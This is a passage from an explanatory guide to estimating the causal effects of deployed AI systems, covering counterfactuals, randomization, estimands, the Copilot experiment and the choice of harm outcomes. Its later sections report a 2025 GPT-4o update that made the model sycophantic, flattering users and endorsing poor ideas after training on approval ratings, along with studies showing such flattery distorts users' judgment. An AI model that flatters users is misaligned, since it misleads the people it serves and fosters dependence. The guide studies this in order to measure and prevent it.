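# Estimating the causal effect of an AI deployment on real-world outcomes

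## What it means to measure an AI deployment's effect

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use in a real setting, for example as a chatbot on a support line, an advice app for farmers, or a note-taking tool in a clinic. The deployment's causal effect on an outcome is the difference between the outcome with the system in use and what it would have been without the system. The outcome may be one the operator set out to improve, such as waiting times, or one the operator never meant to change.

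The statistical ideas behind such estimates are much older than AI. Jerzy Neyman set out the central one in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to studies without randomization. Evaluators began applying these ideas to AI only recently, and the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, noted that they had completed few such studies.

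### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

A unit is anything that could either have the system or go without it, such as a customer, a clinic or a sales team. In the framework, each unit has two numbers. Y(1) is its outcome with the system, and Y(0) is its outcome without it. The system's effect on the unit is Y(1) − Y(0). For example, if a customer would complain after dealing with an AI assistant (Y(1) = 1) but would not complain otherwise (Y(0) = 0), the assistant's effect on that customer is one complaint.

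Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The score that child would have had under the standard programme can never be observed. Similarly, a company can log every word its assistant exchanges with a customer and still have no record of Y(0), the outcome that customer would have had without the assistant, which is called the counterfactual.

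Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed the same without the intervention. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, because the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Anyone who compares an organization's figures before and after an AI system arrives makes the same assumption, usually without stating it, but an organization is much less likely than a dark room to stay the same on its own.

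The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each individual. This average effect is written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average, and it equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The second form is useful because we can learn about its two averages from different units, using those with the system for E[Y(1)] and those without it for E[Y(0)].

An average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. If an assistant prevents 300 complaints among fluent English speakers and causes 300 among everyone else, its average effect on complaints is zero. Holland noted that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about. Analysts can partly check for this variation by estimating the effect separately within subgroups, and the UK guidance asks evaluators to design studies that allow this.

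Y(0) also needs a definition, because "without the system" can mean several things. Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), written mainly for builders of AI tools in low- and middle-income countries, lists a simpler chatbot, a human teacher and a paper-based process as possible comparisons. The same AI tutor could do very well compared with a paper-based process but poorly compared with a teacher.

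### Confounding and random assignment

Comparing people who use a system with people who do not can mislead us about its average effect, because the two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome. Suppose a hospital offers its doctors an AI tool for writing clinical notes, and the careful doctors adopt it first. Without the tool, these doctors would have made errors in 2% of their notes, and their colleagues in 6%. If the tool adds one percentage point to any doctor's error rate, the hospital will see errors in 3% of users' notes and 6% of non-users' notes, so the tool will appear to halve the error rate even though it increases it.

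Holland's paper contains the algebra for this. If the effect is the same for everyone, then

users' average − non-users' average = effect + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0)).

In the hospital, the observed difference is the tool's effect plus the difference that would have existed without the tool: −3 = 1 + (2 − 6). Confounding is the mixing of this second difference with the effect, and a confounder is whatever produces that difference, here the doctors' carefulness. Analysts can adjust for confounders they have measured, such as years of experience, but carefulness and motivation rarely appear in a database. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that, in workplaces generally, staff who adopt AI may differ in motivation and other organizational changes may coincide with its arrival, so AI use and performance can rise together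 with no causal link between them.

Random assignment makes the term in brackets zero on average. If a coin toss decides which doctors get the tool, neither carefulness nor any other trait of the doctors, measured or not, influences who gets it. The two groups then have the same Y(0) on average, so the difference between their observed outcomes estimates the effect. One particular set of tosses can still put somewhat more careful doctors in one group, but statisticians know how to quantify this chance variation, whereas the bias it replaces is of unknown size.

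Access to AI systems is unusually easy to randomize. The UK guidance says digital delivery lets evaluators control who can use a system and when, which would be hard to do with a new road.

### A support centre's complaints

The following example is invented. A support centre finds that 5.0% of the customers who contact it go on to file a complaint. It introduces an AI assistant, but withholds it from a randomly chosen group of customers, who continue to get the old service. A month later the figures are these:

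| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with the assistant | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Randomly withheld group | 5.0% | 3.5% |

In the top row, complaints fall by a fifth with the assistant. The bottom row is the best available estimate of what would have happened without it. Complaints would have fallen further, to 3.5%, perhaps because the company repaired a confusing billing page in the same month. The assistant's estimated effect is therefore 4.0 − 3.5 = +0.5 percentage points, which means it raised complaints and cancelled a third of the improvement that would have happened without it. A manager who credits the assistant with the fall in the top row gets both the sign and the size of its effect wrong.

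This reading assumes that the assistant did not affect service for customers without access to it. If it took over the easy questions and shortened the queue for human staff, those customers would benefit too, and 3.5% would no longer represent a world without the assistant. The result is an intention-to-treat effect because it counts all customers in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they talked to the assistant.

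### How sure the estimate is

Chance alone would produce some gap between two random groups, so an estimate needs a measure of its own precision. The standard error is that measure: roughly, how far the estimate would typically stray from the truth if someone could repeat the whole study many times. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₀, in groups of n₁ and n₀ independent customers, it is

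√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

With 20,000 customers in each group, the centre counts 800 complaints in one group and 700 in the other. The estimated difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.19 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.13 to 0.87 points.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that across many valid uses of the procedure, 95% of such intervals will contain the true effect. People often misread the figure as a 95% chance that the truth lies inside one particular interval. Validity depends on how the study is conducted and on how results are chosen for reporting, so an analyst who tests twenty outcomes and presents the most striking one can no longer rely on the 95%.

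A smaller study, with 2,000 customers per group and 80 complaints against 70, gives the same estimate of +0.5 points, but the interval widens to −0.7 to +1.7. Many reports would describe this as "no significant difference in complaints", and many readers would conclude that the assistant is harmless. Greenland and colleagues list this inference among their common errors. The small study is compatible with no effect, but it is equally compatible with a rise of 1.0 points, twice the harm the big study found, because zero and 1.0 are equally far from the estimate. When side effects are the concern, the harmful end of the interval, here +1.7 points, is usually the first number to look at.

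Conventions about significance can make this worse. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system had no effect and every other assumption held. In the larger study it is just under 0.01, which meets the customary cut-off of 0.05 but not the cut-off of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for novel causal claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The stricter cut-off makes sense for a vendor's claim of benefit, but it makes real harms easier to dismiss when applied to evidence of harm. The same guidelines favor reporting effect sizes and intervals over stating only whether a result is significant, which reduces the problem.

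They also offer a template for stating a result, which works well as a test of whether a claim is complete. A completed version for the support centre would be: "Among customers who contacted the centre that month, assignment to the AI assistant caused an estimated rise of 0.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87) in the share who complained, compared with the existing service, over one month; other centres and longer periods need further evidence." The claim "The assistant reduced complaints by a fifth" does not fit the template because it doesn't specify a counterfactual.

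### What an offline benchmark leaves out

Most published evidence about AI systems comes from offline benchmarks, which test a model's outputs on fixed tasks without real users or real consequences. The support centre, for example, might have given the assistant 1,000 archived questions and scored its replies against approved answers. The scores would describe the replies and help the centre choose between two models, but they would measure neither Y(1) nor Y(0), because no customer took part.

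*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between first-order and second-order effects. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as an accurate or toxic answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using the system. The paper argues that the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they cannot account for how people interpret AI output and act on it. It is a position paper and does not measure this, but the reasoning holds without a measurement because several steps separate a good answer from a good outcome, and a benchmark measures none of them.

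FarmerChat, an AI advice service for smallholder farmers run by Digital Green, illustrates the links. According to the Center for Global Development post *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, additional training raised the model's average recall, the share of the correct content that it retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop-advice benchmark.

Whether farmers use the service at all depends on other things. Dropping a lengthy registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%, and waiving mobile data charges in one partnership coincided with 31% more queries. Only 35% of users are women, and interviews suggested that low trust made women cautious. How people use the service is harder to interpret. Farmers who opened visual stories had longer sessions, but CGD concedes that this could reflect confusion as easily as interest.

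The service's effect also depends on what it displaces. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users reported taking practical action on their farms because of its advice. Some of them might have done the same on a neighbour's advice, or followed better advice from somewhere else, and a survey of users cannot separate these cases. Digital Green is running randomized trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux to study later effects on harvests and incomes. Until those results are available, the doubling in recall is evidence that the model improved, but very little evidence of how the service affects farms.

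The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in controlled tests than in real conditions. It attributes part of the gap to faults in the tests, such as outdated questions or questions that were in the models' training data. Better tests and stronger models can narrow that part. But even a perfect test score would not show who uses the model, what it replaces, or what effect it has a year later.

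Benchmarks are still needed because they are cheap and can expose a harmful output before any customer sees it, which a field study cannot do. The US standards institute NIST makes a similar point in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026. It describes benchmarks as particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but unable to meet every evaluation objective.

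### Ways to supply the missing outcome

Studies of deployed systems often use four designs to estimate Y(0), and these overlap in practice. In a holdout design, the operator withholds a deployed system from a randomly chosen group, as the support centre did, and analysts compare everyone else with that group. In a randomized rollout, the organization randomly selects who receives the system, or who receives it first. Randomizing the order suits an organization that intends to give the system to everybody eventually. A field experiment is a randomized experiment run where people ordinarily work, learn, buy or receive care. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated units, such as other cities or firms, that analysts build to match a treated unit's past and then use to estimate its counterfactual.

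Synthetic controls don't use random assignment, so they rely on the assumption that a match in the past would have continued. Randomized studies of AI have other problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run, or were running, studies of how access to AI changes human performance. The researchers described problems with both potential outcomes. Developers may update a model halfway through a study, so Y(1) may not refer to a single system. Y(0) is the outcome without AI, but AI tools are now so common at work that it can be hard to keep a control group from using them. The studies they discussed were also mostly small, with a median of 110 participants. At the support centre's complaint rates, a study of that size would produce about two complaints in the group with the assistant and about two in the group without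 it.

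## Defining the comparison the estimate will make

The support centre's estimate compared an AI assistant with the existing service, for customers who made contact, over one month. Those details are part of the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. An estimand specifies what is compared, for whom, on what outcome and over what period. Two careful studies of the same system can reach opposite conclusions because they have different estimands, so it makes sense to choose the estimand before collecting any data.

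### What the system replaces

Consider an invented example in which a city's benefits office offers an AI assistant that helps people fill in their claims. Of the eligible people who start a claim with the current version, 6% submit a form with an error that costs them money, and 13% give up before submitting anything. The table shows what would happen to the same people under four alternatives, and the assistant's effect relative to each, in percentage points.

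| Alternative | Costly errors | Assistant's effect on errors | Giving up | Assistant's effect on giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper form, no help | 12% | −6 | 10% | +3 |
| Previous version of the assistant | 6.2% | −0.2 | 13% | 0 |
| Free general-purpose chatbot | 7% | −1 | 12% | +1 |
| Trained human adviser | 4% | +2 | 8% | +5 |

Any of these could appear in a report as the assistant's "marginal effect". The assistant halves costly errors compared with the paper form, but increases them by 50% compared with a human adviser.

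The previous version is the usual baseline when a software company tests an update, and here the update does almost nothing. The product as a whole still has a large effect, because the two comparisons measure different steps:

new version vs paper form = (new version vs previous version) + (previous version vs paper form)

For errors, this is −6 = −0.2 + (−5.8). Testing the update gives the company an estimate of the first term only.

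Comparing two versions of the assistant can also hide a harm they share. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells some eligible people that they are unlikely to qualify, so that three more in every hundred give up than with the paper form. If both versions do this equally often, a test of one against the other will show no difference in how many people give up. The company could run such a test at every release without learning that the assistant discourages valid claims.

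The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer about to release an update needs to compare it with the previous version, while an office choosing between the assistant and more staff needs to compare the assistant with a human adviser. Someone who wants to know what the deployment did to the city needs to know what claimants would have done if the office had never introduced the assistant, which would have varied from person to person. If half would have used the free chatbot, 30% the paper form alone and 20% an adviser, and each group would have had the average results in the table, then 7.9% would have made costly errors (0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 4) and 10.6% would have given up. In that case, the deployment reduced the share making costly errors by 1.9 percentage points and increased the share giving up by 2.4 points. Withdrawing the assistant today could have a different effect,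 since people may have got out of the habit of managing without it.

This kind of estimate also goes out of date when the alternatives change. If the free chatbot improves until its users make costly errors only 6% of the time, the assistant's benefit shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.4, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

### Access or use

People often ignore the tools they are given, so the effect of offering a system differs from the effect of using it. The support centre estimated the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of the offer averaged over users and non-users.

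Comparing users with non-users to estimate the effect of use would bring back the confounding that random assignment removed. A better method keeps the randomized comparison and rescales it:

effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share using the system among those offered it − share using it among those not offered it)

Compliers are people who would use the system if offered it but not otherwise. The formula works because the offer doesn't change whether anyone else uses the system, since some people would use it without an offer and others would never use it. If the offer affects outcomes only through use, it leaves both of these groups' outcomes unchanged, so the whole intention-to-treat effect comes from the compliers. For example, if 40% of workers are compliers and the tool saves each of them ten minutes, the offer saves an average of four minutes per worker, and dividing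 four by 0.4 recovers the ten. Economists call the result a local average treatment effect and the method instrumental variables.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The offer must be assigned at random, and it must increase use, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. There must be no one who would use the system only if they were not offered it. One person's offer must not affect another person's outcome. The offer must also affect outcomes only through use, which is called the exclusion restriction. A firm can easily violate this last assumption, for instance by pairing the offer with a training course that changes how people work whether or not they use the system.

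### Microsoft's Copilot experiment

A large field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software, shows how much the distinction matters. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which ran between September 2023 and October 2024, when each firm could buy only 300 licences. Participating firms randomly assigned some of these within a pool of suitable workers and were meant to keep to that assignment for six months. Microsoft's software logged how long people spent on email, in meetings and in documents, but the researchers did not see the content of anyone's work. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft.

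The baseline was whatever tools the workers already had. Both groups could use other AI tools such as ChatGPT, and some control workers obtained Copilot licences anyway. The results therefore describe the effect of adding Copilot in 2023 and 2024, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

Workers offered Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email than the control group, from a starting point of about 11.5 hours. The estimate for workers who used it regularly was nearly 3 hours. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in take-up:

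1.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 47%

That figure is close to half because the researchers counted workers as users if they opened Copilot in at least 42% of weeks, the median among workers offered it. About half of the workers offered Copilot therefore had to qualify, and the control workers with licences presumably reduced the difference a little.

These numbers come from the first version of the paper, dated April 2025, which reports a sample of 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Microsoft's page for the paper still shows them. A May 2025 revision raised the sample to 7,137 workers at 66 firms, with 6,441 of the workers in the email analysis, and changed the cut-off for counting someone as a user to half of all weeks. A later abstract changed the definition of a user again and covers only the second half of the experiment.

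| Version | Who counts as a user | Effect of access (hours a week) | Effect of use (hours a week) | Difference in take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Used Copilot in at least 42% of weeks | −1.4 | about −3 | 47% (implied) |
| May 2025 | Used Copilot in at least 50% of weeks | −1.3 | −3.6 | 36% (implied) |
| Later abstract | "Used this tool", months four to six | about −1.6 (implied) | −2 | about 80% |

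The access effect in the last row is 2 × 0.8, assuming that no control workers used Copilot. Across the three versions, the effect of access varies by no more than about a third of an hour, while the effect of use ranges from 2 to 3.6 hours. Much of that range probably comes from differences in the definition of a user. Dillon and colleagues note in the May version that more than 90% of the workers offered Copilot tried it at least once, so counting any use would give an effect of use of about 1.4 hours, only slightly larger than the effect of access.

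A high cut-off also tends to exaggerate the effect of use. A worker who opened Copilot in 40% of weeks counts as a non-user in both the April and the May versions, but may well have saved some time by using it. Any such saving violates the exclusion restriction, and the formula attributes it to the regular users. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) shows that reducing graded use to a yes-or-no variable can substantially inflate this kind of estimate.

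To see how large the problem might be, suppose 100 workers with licences together save 129 hours a week, in line with the May estimate. Of these, 36 are regular users, 55 are occasional users who save half an hour each, and nine never use the tool. The occasional users account for 27.5 hours, which leaves 101.5 hours for the regular users. That is 2.8 hours each, but the formula would give 3.6. An analyst can avoid the cut-off by dividing by the average amount of use instead. Workers offered Copilot used it in 41% of weeks on average. If the control group never used it and the savings occurred only in weeks of use, this implies a saving of a little over three hours per week of use.

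Press coverage favored the larger number. ITPro's *Microsoft says workers should believe the hype with AI tools* reported that workers saved nearly three hours a week on email. A firm that relied on that figure when giving licences to 1,000 similar workers would expect to save nearly 3,000 hours a week, but the April estimate of the effect of access implies about 1,400.

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues suggest in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) that the effect of use still matters to organizations that train their staff well or plan to take licences back from people who rarely use them. They expect the long-run effect of such tools to fall between the two estimates, because more people will use them but may benefit less than the early enthusiasts did. The formula cannot confirm this forecast because it gives no information about people who would not have used the tool when offered it.

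The effect of access depends on how the organization introduced the system. In the May version, the average licensed worker's use of Copilot ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their use better than their previous working habits or industry did. A firm that expects much higher or lower use than the average in the experiment should not assume it will get the average effect.

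When the outcome is a harm, low take-up can make the effect of access look reassuringly small. If 5% of the people offered a tool use it, and it raises the rate of some injury among them by 2 percentage points, the intention-to-treat effect is only 0.1 points. Dividing by take-up recovers the 2 points but also multiplies the standard error by about 20. The result gives a better idea of how badly users might be affected, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that they are affected.

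### One more user or everyone

Nearly all of a Copilot user's colleagues worked without it. The median worker in the May version had one close coworker with a licence. This may explain why email time fell while time in meetings did not change significantly, even though people used Copilot most in meetings. As Dillon and colleagues point out, people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, but a group has to agree to have shorter or fewer meetings. They looked for larger changes among workers whose close colleagues had more licences and found no significant differences. Even in that group, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about an office where everybody has it.

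The effect on one more user is the change in a person's outcome when that person gets the system and everyone else's access stays as it is. The global effect is the difference between everyone having the system and no one having it. If Y(own access, others' access) is a person's outcome, the two averages are

effect on one more user = E[Y(1, others as now) − Y(0, others as now)]

global effect = E[Y(1, everyone) − Y(0, no one)]

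The effect of access on one more user and the global effect of giving everyone access are equal if people's outcomes depend only on their own access, but otherwise they can have opposite signs. For example, a writing tool might save each user an hour a week on email but make the messages longer, so that the user's colleagues spend a total of 1.5 more hours a week reading them. In a trial that gives the tool to a random half of a large office, both halves receive the longer messages, so the extra reading cancels out and the tool appears to save an hour per user. If everyone adopts it, each person saves an hour of writing but spends 1.5 more hours reading, a net loss of half an hour a week. The trial correctly estimates the effect on one more user, but its result would be a badly biased estimate of the global effect.

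An employee deciding whether to use the tool can reasonably rely on the trial's estimate, but the employer cannot, even when deciding whether to buy one extra licence, because it also pays for the colleagues' reading time. The global effect is usually the relevant quantity for a decision about the whole office, or for a regulator's decision about a whole market.

### Averages and subgroups

All of these effects are averages, so they can hide harm to a minority. In the benefits office, 13% of claimants gave up with both the previous version and the new one, so the update had no average effect on giving up. Suppose one claimant in ten has an income that varies from month to month, and the update handles such incomes badly.

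| | Share of claimants | Giving up, previous version | Giving up, new version | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 90% | 12.5% | 12.0% | −0.5 |
| Varying income | 10% | 17.5% | 22.0% | +4.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0 |

A large enough study would estimate the bottom row very precisely but still not reveal the problem. Including the subgroup effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | group], in the estimand fixes this.

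Analysts should define the groups by characteristics that people had before the system arrived. "People who had used the product for a year at launch" is a suitable group, but "people who use the new feature heavily" is not, because the system influences who belongs to it. Analysts should also name the groups in advance and keep them few, because if they search through enough groups, one will show an alarming result by chance. Subgroup estimates are also less precise, with a standard error about three times as large as the whole sample's for a group that makes up a tenth of it.

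Whether an effect differs between two groups depends on the difference between the two estimates and its standard error, not on whether each estimate is statistically significant. At the firms that shared job titles, Dillon and colleagues compared managers with other staff. A Copilot licence cut the average time to reply to an email by 44 minutes among non-managers and raised it by 6 minutes among managers, each with a standard error of 14. The gap of about 50 minutes has a standard error of roughly 20 if the two estimates are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Total time spent reading email fell by 8 minutes a week among non-managers and 5 among managers, with standard errors of 4 and 6. The first of these results is on the border of significance and the second is far from significant, but they differ by only 3 minutes, with a standard error of about 7, so they give no reason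 to think that the licence affected reading time differently in the two groups.

In the same paper, average time in meetings barely changed, but that average may hide opposite effects, since as many firms had significant decreases as significant increases. Some of these results are probably noise, because even if Copilot had no effect at any of the 56 firms, about three would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance, in either direction. A firm whose meetings got longer would need a larger or repeated experiment to find out whether Copilot was the cause.

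## Choosing outcomes that can show harm

Because the benefits office counted the people who gave up, it could see that its assistant drove some claimants away. If it had recorded only costly errors, the assistant would have looked like a clear improvement on the paper form. Random assignment would not have revealed this harm, because it removes bias only from estimates for the outcomes a study records.

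OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week.

### The GPT-4o update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers built many candidate versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. One change in the update was to add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model's high-scoring replies more likely.

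None of the pre-launch checks described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the merits, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran small A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons of two versions of a product, and tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

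The offline results generally looked good, and one version, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the two accounts differ on how specific their warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favorable numbers, and it launched the model because users in the A/B tests liked it.

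OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One user asked it, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the March version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

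The March version was sycophantic too, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. As with the two versions of the benefits assistant, an A/B test of HH against the March version would not have detected any sycophancy common to both.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

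Later reporting shows how much user approval had mattered inside OpenAI. A Wall Street Journal story by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes dashboards of daily active users and an internal "win rate" from side-by-side comparisons. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user preferences barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' replies. Some staff had warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says it has since limited their influence on training, but in December 2025 Altman told employees to make "better use of user signals".

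### Sound groups, wrong outcome

OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as a measure of whether GPT-4o was good for people. The A/B tests probably estimated the effect on approval correctly, and neither OpenAI nor the Times describes any fault in how the company assigned users to versions. Many people did like the model, and when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers.

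Approval and daily return are proxy outcomes, quickly measured quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters. There are sensible reasons to use them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its spokesperson told the Times that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. But a proxy that tracks welfare across ordinary replies can still mislead about a particular change. Suppose each point of accuracy raises both approval and welfare by one point, while each point of flattery raises approval by one point and lowers welfare by one point. Updates that change only accuracy move approval and welfare together. An update that adds three points of flattery and removes one point of accuracy raises approval by two points and lowers welfare by four.

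Training on a proxy makes such an update more likely. OpenAI rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge the updated model, so a behavior that raised ratings without helping users would have looked good in both training and evaluation.

A proxy can also improve when the real outcome does not. In a Kenyan trial of an AI tool for clinicians, care decisions improved but patient outcomes did not measurably change.

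Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that users approved more of a sycophantic model even though it worsened their judgment. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1.0 points more in the right (95% interval 0.8 to 1.3) and were about 0.5 points less willing to take steps such as apologizing (0.2 to 0.75). They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that participants rated the sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality.

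A company that ran this experiment and recorded only ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model. The evidence of harm has limits because the researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, and some participants may have been in the right.

Asking users again later, as OpenAI planned, should catch some of the harms that immediate ratings miss. Sharma (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, approval fell below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or on messages it had drafted for them. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. These are correlations among people who chose to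 leave ratings, but they suggest that even a late satisfaction survey could miss harm to people who don't know they have been misled. Detecting that harm requires a measure that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as checking the user's beliefs against the facts.

### Giving each plausible harm a measure

Before the study begins, evaluators should list the ways a system could hurt people and choose a measure for each. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming plausible failures in advance and specifying how to detect them. It also suggests categories of harm, including loss of skills, over-reliance, disrupted workflows, unequal effects and psychological harm.

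Complaints about similar systems can also suggest outcomes to measure, even when the allegations are unproven. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight US states filed in October 2026. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data without proper consent. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. The suits themselves are a harm to the organization that deployed the system.

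For the benefits office, part of the list might look like this:

| Who could be hurt | How | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants offered the assistant | It tells eligible people they won't qualify | Share receiving the benefit three months later | Payment records |
| Claimants offered the assistant | It gives confident but wrong advice | Serious errors in a random sample of claims | Blinded expert review |
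| Claimants offered the assistant | They leave confused about their obligations | Score on five factual questions | Survey |
| Claimants who prefer the telephone | The office moves staff off the phone line | Waiting time | Call logs |
| The office | Bad claims lead to disputes | Appeals and staff hours per 1,000 claims | Administrative records |

The telephone row needs a comparison between offices, because everyone who calls the same office waits in the same queue.

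Using several data sources can reveal harms that a single source would miss. Product logs are detailed and inexpensive to collect, but they stop when a person leaves the product, which may be when the harm begins. Payment records cover everyone in both groups, including people who never opened the assistant, but they don't record confusion or distress.

Surveys can measure confusion, but confused people may be less likely to answer them. Suppose the assistant raises the share of badly confused claimants from 5% to 10%, and these claimants answer the survey half as often as everyone else. Among those who answer, the shares will be about 2.6% and 5.3%, so the survey will show an increase of 2.7 percentage points instead of 5.

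In a blinded expert review, the reviewers don't know which group a piece of work came from. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order, using graders with no other role in the study, and checking how well the graders agree. OpenAI could have used this method to measure its testers' unease. For example, it could have shown them 200 pairs of replies, each with one from HH and one from the March version in random order, and asked which was more flattering than the facts justified. If the two versions were equally flattering, the testers would pick HH about 100 times, give or take 7. A count of 130 would have been strong evidence that HH was more flattering, and harder to overrule than the testers' unease alone.

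Harm also goes unnoticed when nobody examines the data that would show it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

No list of harms will be complete, so a study should also invite open reports, using the same channel and wording in both groups. Someone who does not know which group each report came from should sort them, and should read the praise as well as the complaints, because praise can also be a warning sign. Some of the first warnings to reach OpenAI's leaders, in March 2025, were emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had. The guidelines also list a difference between the groups in how many people drop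 out as a signal of harm.

Reports that cover only users can suggest what to measure, but they can't show how much of it the system caused. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. We can't tell from either figure how many of these people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

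### Registering outcomes in advance

Preregistration means filing a dated record of a study's outcomes and planned analyses before collecting any data. The guidelines ask researchers to use a public registry, report every departure from the plan, and separate planned analyses from later ones. The usual purpose is to stop researchers from searching for a flattering result and presenting it as the one they were looking for. When the outcomes include harms, preregistration also makes it harder for an organization to drop an embarrassing outcome after seeing the data.

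In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) give an ethical reason for this kind of care. Field experiments affect their participants directly, so researchers owe them a design that makes good use of their contribution.

The guidelines also ask for a single primary outcome, or a weighted combination fixed in advance. But if the primary outcome is a benefit, readers will tend to treat every harm as a secondary finding, and in a combined score, a larger benefit can outweigh a harm and hide it. Registering one primary benefit and two or three primary harms is a reasonable compromise, as long as the study is large enough to estimate all of them.

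### The cost of testing many outcomes

A long list of harms will produce false alarms. If a system has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

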